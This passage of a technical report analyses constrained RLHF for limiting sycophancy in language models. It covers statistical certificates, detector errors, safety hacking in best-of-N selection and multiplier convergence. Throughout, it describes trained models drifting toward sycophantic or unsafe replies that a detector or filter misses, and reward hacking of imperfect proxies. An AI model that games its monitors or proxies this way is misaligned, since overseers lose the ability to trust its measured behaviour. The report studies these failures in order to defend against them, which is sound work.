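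For sycophancy, dominance adds something to a bound on the average only if the score is graded, because the average of a yes-or-no score already determines its whole distribution. Dominance also pools replies from all prompts. In the example above, the trained model's pooled agreement rate equals the base model's, so dominance holds despite the 49% on prompt A. The constraint used in training is weaker than dominance, because it adds up the parts of the distribution where the trained model does better and ignores the parts where it does worse. The paper acknowledges that this sum does not by itself establish dominance.

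Entesari and Fazlyab limit the share of prompts on which the model gets worse. They store a safe reply for each of 5,000 prompts and count a prompt as a failure if fine-tuning lowers the log-probability of its safe reply by more than 0.1 (about a 10% drop in probability). At most 5% of prompts may fail, and a large improvement on one prompt can't cancel a failure on another. Gradient methods can't work with a count of failures, so the method instead limits a smooth quantity that is never smaller than the failure rate. It corrects each update just enough to keep that quantity within the limit. The correction is exact only if each training step uses the whole data set. With small batches, sampling noise can push the model over the limit, so Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a safety margin.

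This kind of constraint suits sycophancy well. A developer could allow agreement to rise by more than, say, 5 percentage points on at most 5% of false-claim prompts. The shared-multiplier solution would violate this limit, because it raises agreement by 19 points on half of the prompts. Users whose prompts fall in the exempt 5% would still be unprotected, and the constraint doesn't determine who they are.

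Whether training can control the worst cases may depend on the task. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) examined 38 training runs of simulated agents in a hazardous navigation task, then tested whether training could control the least safe episodes in four navigation and four locomotion tasks. In navigation, safe episodes either earned little reward or were too rare to make the least safe tenth safer. In locomotion, safe episodes were common and earned high reward. If language models behave similarly, a per-prompt limit will reduce reward only slightly where the model often writes a correction that users like, and much more where it seldom does.

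### Testing on held-out prompts

In practice, a developer estimates the average from a sample of prompts, and a model can score well on the prompts it trained on but not on new ones. HC-RLHF, the high-confidence method that Chittepu and colleagues published in 2025, therefore tests the trained model on prompts kept out of training (4,000 in the main experiments). The pessimistic limit it uses in training requires the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay below the real limit, which makes the model more likely to pass the test. If the model fails, the method returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may go back to the base model.

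The upper bound that decides the test comes from Student's t-test:

U = mean + t · s / √m

Here m is the number of test prompts, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and t is the value that a t-distributed variable with m − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds with probability δ. If the sample mean is normally distributed, the true average lies below U with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee depends only on the test, so if training went badly, the method would return fewer models but would not return bad ones more often than δ allows.

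δ limits how often the whole procedure ends with a model that breaks the limit. It does not mean that a model which passed is within the limit with probability 1 − δ. Suppose that every model a developer trains is slightly over the limit and that δ is 10%. Up to one in ten will pass, and all of those will be over the limit.

Chittepu and colleagues checked the guarantee by running the procedure 30 times on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with δ = 0.1. None of the returned models broke the limit. If the runs were independent, this result would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 9.5%, just under the promised 10%. But the runs resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. Every candidate also passed the test, so the experiment includes no case of the method rejecting a bad model.

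A second experiment, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, tested five increasingly strict limits, from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF produced a model within the limit every time, while Safe RLHF met the three loosest limits and failed at −9 and −12. According to the paper, each result comes from a single run, so the experiment cannot estimate either method's failure rate.

Whereas HC-RLHF takes the cost model as given and addresses unseen prompts, Latham and Moharrami take the distribution of prompts as known and address whether a score learned from N human comparisons gives the right average. Their method computes a bound ε on the score's error, tightens the threshold by ε, and searches for the smallest multiplier that meets the tightened threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned policy then meets the original threshold according to the raters' true preferences. If the method can't find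 a policy it can certify, it returns none.

The error ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, under assumptions that are hard to meet for a language model. The true score must be a linear function of known features, and the algorithm must compute exact averages over a finite set of replies. The basic formula for ε also contains a factor that grows like exp(2B), where B bounds the size of the score's weights. The fitted weights in the paper's experiment reach 116, which makes this version of the bound too loose to be useful, though the paper also derives a sharper one. In the experiment, the policy chooses between two existing replies to each prompt. The experiment uses a different algorithm from the certified one, so it does not test the certificate.

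The two guarantees could complement each other, since each assumes what the other is meant to bound. Both are about averages, so neither would show the 49% on prompt A.

### What a test of 1,000 prompts can show

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 independent false-claim prompts, draws one reply to each, and finds that 30 replies endorse the claim. The measured rate is 3%. Hoeffding's inequality, which Chittepu and colleagues offer as an alternative to the t-test, gives an upper bound for any score between 0 and 1:

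U = mean + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

With δ = 0.05 and m = 1,000, the added term is 3.9 percentage points, so a measured rate of 3% gives a bound of 6.9%. The developer can't certify a threshold of 5% with that bound. Doing so at the same measured rate would take about 3,750 prompts.

Hoeffding's inequality is loose here because it allows for any distribution of scores, including ones that vary much more than a rare yes-or-no event. For yes-or-no scores, an exact calculation finds the highest true rate at which 30 or fewer flagged replies would still turn up 5% of the time.

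| Flagged replies out of 1,000 | t-test | Exact | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 6.9% |
| 0 | 0% | 0.3% | 3.9% |

The t-test works well with 30 flagged replies but fails with none, because the standard deviation is then zero and the formula gives an upper bound of zero however few prompts the developer tested. For no flagged replies in 1,000 prompts, the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 0.3%, since a model with that true rate would produce no flagged replies about 5% of the time. The exact bound is therefore the right choice for a strict threshold on a yes-or-no score.

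All three bounds require independent prompts. If the 1,000 prompts are paraphrases of 50 false claims, and the model treats every paraphrase of a claim alike, the test contains only 50 independent observations, and the exact bound with no flagged replies becomes 5.8%. Drawing 20 replies to each of 50 prompts has the same problem, although it measures the rate on those 50 prompts more precisely.

We can infer little about a single prompt from even the best result in the table. If the true average is 0.3%, the model could still agree at least half the time on up to 0.6% of prompts. If the share were that high, a test of 1,000 prompts would include about six of these on average, but it couldn't measure the rate on the ones it left out.

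### What voids the certificate

A certificate holds for one model, tested once, on a particular population of prompts. Developers can easily break these conditions without noticing.

Suppose a developer trains 20 models, each slightly over the limit, and tests them at δ = 0.05. With a separate test set for each, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. With a shared test set, the chance is probably lower because the results are correlated, but the 5% guarantee no longer applies to the model the developer picks. This mistake is easy to make with HC-RLHF, because the natural response to "No Solution Found" is to change something, train again and reuse the same test prompts.

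A developer can correct for this by dividing δ among all the models tested. *C-SafeGen* (2026), which certifies settings of a system that guards a model's output, divides δ among all the candidate settings in this way. With 20 models and δ = 0.05, an equal split gives each model 0.0025, and the exact bound for a model with no flagged replies rises from 0.3% to 0.6%. The increase is small, but the correction works only if the developer counts every run, including abandoned ones. Latham and Moharrami's bound doesn't need the correction because it covers all policies at once.

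The same problem is harder to notice when test results influence a choice made before the final run, such as which training data to keep. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives the corresponding rule for certifying judge models. The pretrained model underneath the judge may already contain a lot of information about the kind of data being used, but the developer must have chosen that model without looking at the certification sample.

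A change in the population of prompts is harder to correct for. Suppose prompts A and B represent two kinds of user, and a developer sets the shared multiplier on an equal mix. If 80% of actual users write prompts like A, the average agreement rate rises from 30% to 41%, although the model hasn't changed. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, which calibrates a single multiplier on a small set of prompts, warns of this kind of mismatch. Chittepu and colleagues likewise assume that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in training, and note that users may rephrase requests to evade detection.

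A certificate gives no information about new kinds of prompt. A test made of trivia questions with planted errors, for example, leaves out people who describe a quarrel and hope to hear that they were right. If 5% of prompts in use come from outside the tested population, the overall sycophancy rate could be as high as 5.3%, even when the tested population's rate is 0.3%.

Long conversations are a special case of the same problem. A test of single replies covers the first turn, but by the tenth turn the prompt contains the user's objections and the model's own earlier answers. The sycophancy rate could rise or fall as a result, though there is some reason to expect a rise, since Yao and colleagues found that models after pretraining dropped correct answers when a user merely objected. Even if each reply had an independent 3% chance of being sycophantic, a 20-turn conversation would have a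 46% chance of containing at least one sycophantic reply.

A developer can instead certify whole conversations, by treating each as one observation and flagging it if any reply is sycophantic. Recorded conversations with an older model aren't suitable for this test, because the new model's replies would change what users write next. The developer needs live or simulated users, and if they are simulated, the certificate applies only to real users who behave like them.

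A certificate applies to one set of weights, so a customer who fine-tunes a certified model for a narrow task has an uncertified model. Entesari and Fazlyab cite evidence that fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the new data are harmless. The customer can test the model again, on fresh prompts if the old results influenced the adaptation, or constrain the fine-tuning itself. Entesari and Fazlyab's method constrains the fine-tuning, and they report that it outperformed existing defences when half of the training examples were harmful. But it limits failures only on the stored safety prompts, so certifying the adapted model's behaviour on new prompts would still require a held-out test.

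## What the bound is worth when the detector makes mistakes

The calculations so far assumed that the detector flags every sycophantic reply and no others. Testing on held-out prompts does not remove this assumption, because the same detector usually scores the test. When Chittepu and colleagues checked their high-confidence guarantee, they used a cost model they had trained to classify replies as harmful. Their guarantee therefore applies only to that model's scores, and a sycophancy certificate would likewise apply only to its detector's scores.

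### Missed replies and false alarms

Suppose a detector flags 50 out of 1,000 replies to false-claim prompts. Ten of the flagged replies are in fact sound, and the detector has missed another 30 that are sycophantic. The model then gave 50 + 30 − 10 = 70 sycophantic replies. In general,

true rate = measured rate + share of replies that are sycophantic but missed − share of replies that are sound but flagged

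where each share is a fraction of all replies. The identity is only bookkeeping and holds for any model and any detector. It means that if training keeps the measured rate at or below d, the true rate is at most d plus the missed share.

To turn a limit on the score into a limit on sycophancy, a developer also needs a limit on the share of sycophancy that the detector misses. That limit has to hold for the trained model's replies. Validating the detector on the base model's replies is not enough, because training changes which replies are common.

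### How training can enlarge the missed share

Suppose a prompt contains a false claim, and 70% of the base model's replies are sound, 27% are sycophantic and recognised by the detector, and 3% are sycophantic but missed. A missed reply might list only the evidence for the claim without ever endorsing it. Shapira and colleagues mention such selective framing as a reason why agreement is hard to detect. Both kinds of sycophantic reply earn a reward of 1, and sound replies earn 0. The constraint holds the measured rate at 27%, the base model's level.

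In the idealised solution, training multiplies the base probability of each reply by exp(β · reward), and the multiplier λ then reduces the weight of the detected replies until they make up 27% of the total. The other two kinds share the remaining 73% in proportion to their weights. At β = 2, the undetected replies have weight 0.03 × 7.39 = 0.222 and the sound replies have weight 0.70, so

undetected share = 0.73 × 0.222 / (0.222 + 0.70) = 17.6%

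true sycophancy = 27% + 17.6% = 44.6%

At β = 4, the weight of the undetected replies is 0.03 × 54.6 = 1.638, which gives

undetected share = 0.73 × 1.638 / (1.638 + 0.70) = 51.1%

true sycophancy = 27% + 51.1% = 78.1%

| | Sound | Detected | Undetected | True sycophancy | Sycophantic replies that the detector catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 27% | 3% | 30% | 90% |
| β = 1 | 65% | 27% | 8% | 35% | 78% |
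| β = 2 | 55% | 27% | 18% | 45% | 61% |
| β = 4 | 22% | 27% | 51% | 78% | 35% |

The measured rate is exactly 27% in every row. The detector hasn't changed either, but it catches a much smaller share of the sycophancy because training has shifted the model towards sycophantic replies that the detector misses.

The constraint still reduces true sycophancy, which would be 76% at β = 2 and 96% at β = 4 without it. A stricter threshold would reduce it further but could not eliminate it. If the developer allowed no detected sycophancy, the true rate would still be 24% at β = 2 and 70% at β = 4.

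The multiplier does not reveal this. It falls from 0.93 at β = 1 to 0.71 at β = 4 in the closed-form solution, because undetected sycophancy raises the average reward of unflagged replies, so less reward is lost by giving up flagged ones. A developer who watches only the score and the multiplier would think the constraint was getting easier to satisfy.

These figures depend heavily on the reward for undetected sycophancy. If undetected sycophantic replies earned no more than sound ones, true sycophancy would stay at 30% however strongly training optimized for reward. But if one in a hundred of them earned 4 instead of 1, true sycophancy at β = 2 would be 72% instead of 45%, even though the base model writes such a reply only three times in 10,000.

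The missed share therefore stays small after training only if it was very small before. In this example, keeping it below 5% at β = 4 would require a missed share of about 0.1% in the base model. To establish that with 95% confidence, a developer would need roughly 3,000 labelled replies with no misses.

### Correcting the score for known errors

Statisticians have a standard way to correct a rate measured with an imperfect test. It uses the test's sensitivity, here the share of sycophantic replies that the detector flags, and its specificity, the share of sound replies that it leaves alone:

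true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this formula for language models acting as judges. They estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a sample that people have also labelled. They show that the correction still works if the proportion of good and bad replies differs between the labelled sample and the test, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

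Training against a detector can break this condition. In the illustration, the detector has a sensitivity of 0.9 on the base model's replies and a specificity of 1. The formula therefore gives 0.27 / 0.9 = 30% for every trained model, including the one whose true rate is 78%. The formula corrects for changes in how often the model is sycophantic, but not for changes in the form the sycophancy takes.

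A judge's error rates can differ between models even when nobody has trained either model against the judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares the answers of two open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from a public test set. On biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the uncorrected verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same estimated error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The shared correction magnified the error because the judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen.

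The remedy is to label a fresh sample of the trained model's own replies. By the identity, the corrected rate is the measured rate plus the share of missed replies in the sample, minus the share of false alarms. In Fiedler's biology comparison, a refined version of this method got the direction right, but it estimated Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points.

For sycophancy, people could find the problem by labelling even a small sample of replies. At β = 2, a random sample of 100 would contain about 18 sycophantic replies that the detector had missed. If they labelled 300 random replies and found no misses, they could be 95% confident that the missed share was below 1%. This assumes that they can recognise the subtler kinds of sycophancy, which is doubtful given how much raters disagree.

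Without independent human labels, a low score is weak evidence that the true rate is low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored customer-transaction agents and recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. According to the paper, a reported rate of zero from such a judge sets no upper limit on the true rate unless there is independent human data.

### Safety hacking

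Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study the same problem for harmful replies. They look at selecting replies from a finished model, with no training involved. The system samples N replies and returns the highest-reward one that passes a safety filter, or nothing if none pass. They call it safety hacking when the returned reply is unsafe despite passing the filter.

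They divide the failure into contamination, which is the unsafe material the filter lets through, and amplification, which is the further increase from choosing the highest-scoring reply. The filter's accuracy determines only the contamination. Amplification depends on how the reward model ranks the unsafe replies that get through relative to the safe ones.

Their main theorem makes this precise. For some reward level t, let a be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let b be the same probability for an unsafe draw. If at least one unsafe draw scores above t and no safe one does, the system returns an unsafe reply. This happens with probability

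(1 − a)^N − (1 − a − b)^N

so the chance of safety hacking is at least this large. Suppose that 1% of draws are unsafe replies that pass the filter and outscore every possible safe reply. The chance of returning one is then at least 63% with 100 draws and 99% with 500. More generally, the chance approaches certainty as N grows if unsafe replies have the heavier upper tail, meaning that they dominate at the highest reward levels. A corollary shows that this can happen even when the filter and the reward model both have an arbitrarily small average error. If the unsafe replies make up one draw in a thousand, about 3,000 draws are enough for a 95% chance of returning one.

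The authors illustrate the theorem with a simulation in which 39% of replies are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the rest. The reward model's errors are larger on the unsafe replies, with a heavier tail. As the number of replies drawn, N, rises from 1 to 8,192, the safety-hacking rate rises from 2.3% to 99.96%. When the errors are equally large for both groups, the rate falls to zero by N = 32, so drawing more replies is harmful in this simulation only when combined with the heavier tail.

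The effect was much smaller with real language models. The authors drew 256 replies to each of 714 harmful requests from Qwen2.5-7B, filtered them with Llama Guard 3, and ranked them with Beaver, a public reward model from the Safe RLHF project. They used a separate classifier's labels as the ground truth for safety. The safety-hacking rate rose from 9.1% with one draw to 13.4% with 256. When they replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the replies, filter and labels the same, the rate fell to 6.8%.

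This comparison is the most informative result in the paper because the filter made the same mistakes in both runs. With 256 draws, cases where only unsafe replies passed the filter accounted for 1.6 percentage points under either reward model. The difference came from cases where both safe and unsafe replies passed and the reward model chose an unsafe one, which happened in 11.7% of selections under Beaver and 5.3% under Skywork. The classifier that supplied the labels is also imperfect, so the absolute rates are less certain than the difference between them.

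As a remedy, Wachi and colleagues propose constrained pessimistic sampling. It caps the rewards and samples from the replies that pass, with a limit on how far the higher-scoring ones can crowd out the rest. Let κ be the unsafe share among passing replies before selection, and let C be the average factor by which selection has raised the probability of the replies it returns. They prove that the unsafe share after selection is at most

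κ + √((C − 1) · κ · (1 − κ))

If κ is 3%, the unsafe share can rise to 20% when C is 2, but only to 8.4% when C is 1.1. The remedy does not remove unsafe replies that have already passed, and it is not always safer. With Skywork at 256 draws, it gave an unsafe share of 8.7%, compared with 6.8% for choosing the reply with the highest reward.

The theorem on growing N does not carry over directly to training, because training changes the probabilities themselves instead of choosing among a fixed number of draws. The bound still applies, because its proof does not depend on how the new distribution arose. For the unflagged replies in the sycophancy illustration at β = 2, where κ is 4.1% and C is 2.0, it allows an unsafe share of up to 24%, and the idealised solution reaches exactly that share. Keeping the trained model close to the base model therefore limits how much training can amplify the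 detector's misses, which is one purpose of the KL term. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the same reason for including the term when the reward model is imperfect.

### Goodhart's law with two proxies

These results are examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Skalse and colleagues formalised this idea in 2022, defining reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that lowers the expected true reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding that stronger optimisation against an imperfect reward model can eventually worsen performance as measured by a better one.

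*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports the same pattern in a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy that rewards surface features such as citations and legal phrasing. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 evaluations, while the true reward stayed near zero.

Validation before training can easily miss such a failure. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two of them make up 98% of what the base model produces, and the better of the two earns the higher reward, so the reward looks informative. The third makes up the other 2% and is the worst of the three, but it earns the highest reward, so strong optimisation favours it.

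How bad the outcome gets depends on the size of the rare errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) recounts an analysis that splits the proxy into the true goal and an error. If the goal has the heavier upper tail, optimising the proxy remains useful. If the error does, optimisation becomes useless and, in worse cases, harmful. Wachi and colleagues' condition is similar but compares the reward tails of two groups of replies.

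*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) adds a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. For any fixed amount of information about the true goal, some proxy will improve on the present state if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper expresses that limit with a KL term like the one in RLHF. The β = 1 row is a mild case of this, since most of the damage in the table comes at higher optimisation strengths.

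A constrained sycophancy score differs from the usual case of Goodhart's law because the model gains nothing by lowering the score further once it is below the threshold. But training still maximises the reward, and replies the detector doesn't flag can earn reward without counting towards the constraint. The reward model and the detector are both proxies, and the damage comes from replies on which both are wrong. Missing 3% of sycophantic replies does little harm if the reward model gives them low scores, but a lot if it gives them high scores.

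### Whether a multiplier is gentler on the detector

Supporters of constraints can argue that a multiplier creates less pressure to exploit the detector than a large fixed penalty does. A fixed penalty rewards lower scores however low the score already is, whereas a multiplier shrinks once the score is below the threshold. If the model would meet the threshold without the constraint, the multiplier is zero, so training does not reward exploiting the detector.

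In the illustration, at β = 2, the multiplier settles at 0.88, which makes a flagged reply about 6 times less likely relative to an unflagged reply with the same reward. A fixed penalty of 3 makes it about 400 times less likely. If a network can learn new wordings that the detector does not recognise, training pushes the network towards them much more strongly under the fixed penalty.

This advantage is limited because the multiplier settles above zero if the model would exceed the threshold without a penalty, so training keeps putting some pressure on the detector. A fixed penalty of 0.88 would exert the same pressure.

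Gentler pressure on the detector can also leave more sycophancy overall. In the illustration, the fixed penalty of 3 raises the undetected share from 18% to 24% but nearly eliminates detected sycophancy, so the true rate falls from 45% to about 24%. The idealised solution only reweights replies that the base model already gives, so it leaves out the new wordings that make a large penalty risky. A direct way to test which effect is larger in a real network is to train against one detector and score the result with another, as a Stanford experiment described below did.

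The stronger objection to relying on a multiplier is that the reward still favours whatever the detector misses. In the idealised solution, the ratio of undetected sycophantic replies to sound ones is

(0.03 / 0.70) · exp(β)

and the multiplier does not appear in it. The penalty lowers the share of detected replies, and the probability it frees goes to undetected and sound replies in the ratio that the reward has already set.

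Raising the multiplier until human audits find an acceptable rate does not always fix this. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a small example in which it fails. The agent chooses between a safe action and an unsafe one that earns more reward, but its learned cost model assigns both a cost of zero. Feedback from real costs shows that the agent is violating the limit, so the multiplier grows without bound. The agent keeps choosing the unsafe action because the penalty is the multiplier times the predicted cost, which is still zero. The same would happen in the sycophancy illustration if the developer wanted a true rate of 20% at β = 2. Raising the multiplier can remove only the sycophantic replies that the detector catches, which leaves a true rate of 24%.

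Constraints work much better when the quantity they limit captures the whole problem. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), a simulated cleaning agent could earn reward by covering dirt instead of removing it. The constraint limited exactly the difference between the reward the agent received and the reward it deserved. When trained without the constraint, the agent delivered no dirt. The constraint stopped it from covering dirt, and it delivered two of the four pieces. No sycophancy detector measures that difference so exactly, so the developer also has to reduce the reward for undetected sycophancy, lower the optimisation strength, or train the detector to recognise the sycophancy it has missed.

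### Sound replies that the detector flags

False alarms have a minus sign in the identity, so they make the measured rate overstate sycophancy. Training responds to the measured rate and penalizes a false alarm as much as a correct detection, so this overstatement is not a harmless safety margin.

Suppose a detector flags 8% of sound replies and the threshold is 5%. A model that is never sycophantic then has a measured rate of 8% and violates the constraint. To comply, it has to avoid some of the sound replies that trigger the detector. These are likely to be the ones that most resemble sycophancy, such as a reply that agrees with the correct part of the user's argument before correcting the rest. The model could also lower its measured rate by replacing sound replies that might be flagged with sycophantic ones that the detector misses, and either change would make the model worse.

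The effect is larger if the detector counts all agreement, as the keyword-matching program described earlier does, and the test includes prompts where the user is right. If the user is right on 40% of prompts, a model that judges every claim correctly will agree 40% of the time. It can meet a 10% threshold only by withholding agreement on at least three quarters of the prompts where the user is right. Restricting the score to false-claim prompts, as Shapira and colleagues do, avoids penalising this agreement directly. A network may still generalise from those prompts and disagree with users who are right, and a score that covers only false claims would not show it. A developer can guard against this with a second constraint that sets a minimum rate of agreement with correct claims.

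False alarms matter most once sycophancy has become rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes this point about content moderation, where the relative error from false alarms grows as the true rate falls. If a detector catches 90% of sycophantic replies and wrongly flags 3% of sound ones, a true rate of 1% produces a measured rate of 3.9%, and about three quarters of the flagged replies are sound. A developer who tightens the threshold at this stage mostly penalises sound replies.

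A measured rate below the detector's known false-alarm rate can therefore be a warning sign. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction formula with a classifier whose false-alarm rate is 3.2%. When the measured rate is lower than that, the formula gives a negative result, which the paper replaces with zero. This is reasonable when the error rates are stable and the shortfall is due to chance. After training against a detector, a shortfall too large for chance would show that the model's sound replies trigger the detector less often than those used for calibration, or that the model gives fewer sound replies. Recording the result as zero sycophancy would hide this.

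Some detectors produce false alarms because of how developers train them. Pandit and colleagues criticise the cost model in Safe RLHF for learning from comparisons between replies. Even when both replies are harmless, the model has to give one a higher cost, and the researchers report that it therefore penalises some benign replies heavily. A sycophancy detector trained on comparisons could similarly learn to penalise the friendlier of two accurate replies. Training it on labels that mark each reply as sycophantic or not would avoid that problem.

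Noise alone can make a constraint over-correct, as research on robot planning shows. In *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026), a simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. It arrived safely when given exact distances, but stopped short when the researchers added noise to them, because the planner treated safe areas as dangerous. A sycophancy constraint with a noisy detector could likewise produce a model that hedges or objects when it should agree.

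## Experiments on whether training keeps the measured score below its threshold

The multiplier λ depends only on the measured score. Even if a developer wants only to control that score, training still has to bring its average down to the threshold d and hold it there. The exact solution assumes this happens, but a real run uses noisy batches and stops when the budget runs out. Published runs have missed their thresholds in both directions. Most of them limit harmfulness and a few set targets for other things, such as humour, but none limits sycophancy itself.

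### One pass through the loop

In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues repeat four steps:

1. The model writes two replies to each prompt in a batch.
2. A reward model scores each reply for helpfulness, and a cost model scores it for harmfulness.
3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm makes replies more likely if their reward minus λ times their cost is high. The algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which restricts how far one update can move the model.
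4. The program compares a moving average of the cost with the threshold and raises or lowers λ.

Their rule for the last step multiplies λ by a factor instead of adding to it:

new λ = λ · exp(α · λ · (average cost − threshold))

In their final round of training, α is 0.04, the threshold is −3 and λ starts at 1. If the first average cost is 2, it exceeds the threshold by 5 and λ rises to 1.22. If the next average is 0, λ rises to 1.41. If the one after that is −4, below the threshold, λ falls to 1.34.

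Under this rule λ never reaches zero, and it changes slowly when it is small. If the cost stays 5 above the threshold, λ needs about 46 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1, but only three more to pass 2. If the cost is below the threshold early in training and λ shrinks, λ will be slow to increase when the cost rises later.

Dai and colleagues also divide the reward and the penalty by 1 + λ, which stops the updates from growing with λ. At λ = 1 the reward and the cost have equal weight, and at λ = 9 the reward has a tenth of their combined weight. They don't divide the KL term, so a higher λ also ties the model more closely to the base model. In this report's convention, the optimisation strength β falls from 10 at λ = 1 to 2 at λ = 9.

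The earlier sycophancy illustration shows how much the step size η matters. The base model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, agreeing earns a reward 1 higher than correcting the claim, β is 2 and the threshold is 30%. Suppose training reaches the ideal policy for the current λ, and then λ changes by η times the excess.

| Update | λ (η = 1) | Agreement (η = 1) | λ (η = 6) | Agreement (η = 6) |
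|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 76% | 0 | 76% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 56% | 2.76 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.72 | 43% | 1.04 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 37% | 0.95 | 32% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 34% | 1.08 | 27% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 32% | 0.88 | 35% |
| 20 | 1.00 | 30% | 1.93 | 6% |
| 21 | 1.00 | 30% | 0.50 | 54% |

With η = 1, λ settles at the correct value. With η = 6, the loop comes close to the solution after two updates, then gradually moves away and oscillates permanently. The model agrees 6% of the time if the developer stops after update 20, but 54% of the time after update 21.

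In this example the loop settles only if

η < 2 / (β · d · (1 − d))

which is about 4.8 here. Stronger optimisation lowers the limit, because agreement then reacts more sharply to λ. A developer can avoid oscillation with a very small η, but then λ lags behind. At η = 0.1, agreement takes about 80 updates to come within one percentage point of the threshold, and it is above the threshold the whole time. A run that ends early therefore ends in violation.

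Noise makes the step size harder to choose. If the true rate is 5%, a batch of 64 independent replies measures it with a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, so λ often moves the wrong way near the threshold. A moving average reduces the noise but delays the response, which makes oscillation more likely. Larger samples avoid the delay but take more compute. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) generate 64 replies to each of 600 prompts before every change of λ.

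### Guarantees for the average model and for the final one

Many convergence theorems for this loop cover the average of all the models produced along the way. A short calculation shows why the average is easier to control. Each update adds at least η times the current excess to λ, so after K updates

average excess ≤ (final λ − starting λ) / (η · K)

If λ stays bounded, the average excess shrinks towards zero as training goes on. In the η = 6 run, the first 20 models agree 31.6% of the time on average, close to the threshold, but the last few of them alternate between very low and very high rates.

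Guaranteed improvement can also be slow. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) cites a result for general smooth policies in which the bound on the violation shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of updates, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many updates.

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, prove a bound for a method that trains directly on pairs of replies, without a separate reward model. Their algorithm produces K models and returns one at random, and the proof covers only that random choice. A developer could use the guarantee by keeping every model and picking one at random for each conversation. Averaging the models' parameters would not have the same effect, because the resulting model's behaviour is generally not the average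 of theirs. Developers normally release the last model, which the guarantee does not cover.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two ways of adding up violations over training. The soft total lets rounds below the limit offset rounds above it, and the hard total counts only the rounds above it. They note that the soft total can be zero while the hard total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In the oscillating run, the soft total likewise stays near zero over 1,000 rounds of the final pattern, but the hard total grows by about 0.24 every two rounds and reaches 118. Here the offsetting happens between successive versions of the model, whereas an average constraint allows similar offsetting between prompts.

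Zhou and colleagues give an algorithm whose hard total grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. It chooses each policy using a deliberately pessimistic estimate of how well that policy meets the limit. Their theorems cover control problems with unknown dynamics, not language models. Zhou and colleagues also note that the guarantee does not make every round safe.

For a released model, the relevant result is whether the final policy converges. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) explains why it can fail to do so under the standard loop. In a simple problem where the two players' variables are multiplied together, each variable is updated using the other's previous value, so the pair circles the solution and moves slightly further from it with every step. The KL term in RLHF damps this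 motion, but not always enough.

The test case has the same numbers as the illustration, except that β is 20. The base model chooses the rewarded action 30% of the time, and the limit is also 30%, so the best policy is the base model itself. The standard loop still oscillates without settling when the step size for λ is 0.6. The formula above gives a maximum step size of 0.48 for a policy trained fully in each round. If the policy takes only one small step at the same time as λ, the maximum is about 0.24. A smaller step should therefore have worked, though more slowly.

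Li and colleagues instead use an "optimistic" update, which relies on a prediction of the other variable's next value. In their language-model runs, λ responds to twice the current excess minus the previous one. If the excess has fallen from 0.40 to 0.25, λ moves as if the excess were already 0.10, which reduces the overshoot. They prove that, with suitable step sizes, the final policy approaches the optimum at a geometric rate when training optimises over policies directly. For a network, they prove only that the policy converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on the errors in each update.

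They also compared the two loops on Alpaca-7B, using the reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF. The optimistic version met the safety constraint with competitive reward, while the standard version ended with worse safety scores. But they had chosen large steps to make the standard loop unstable. Their step for λ was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF, and their learning rate for the model was about five times as high. The experiment shows that instability can affect a real language model, but gives little evidence of how often it does at ordinary settings.

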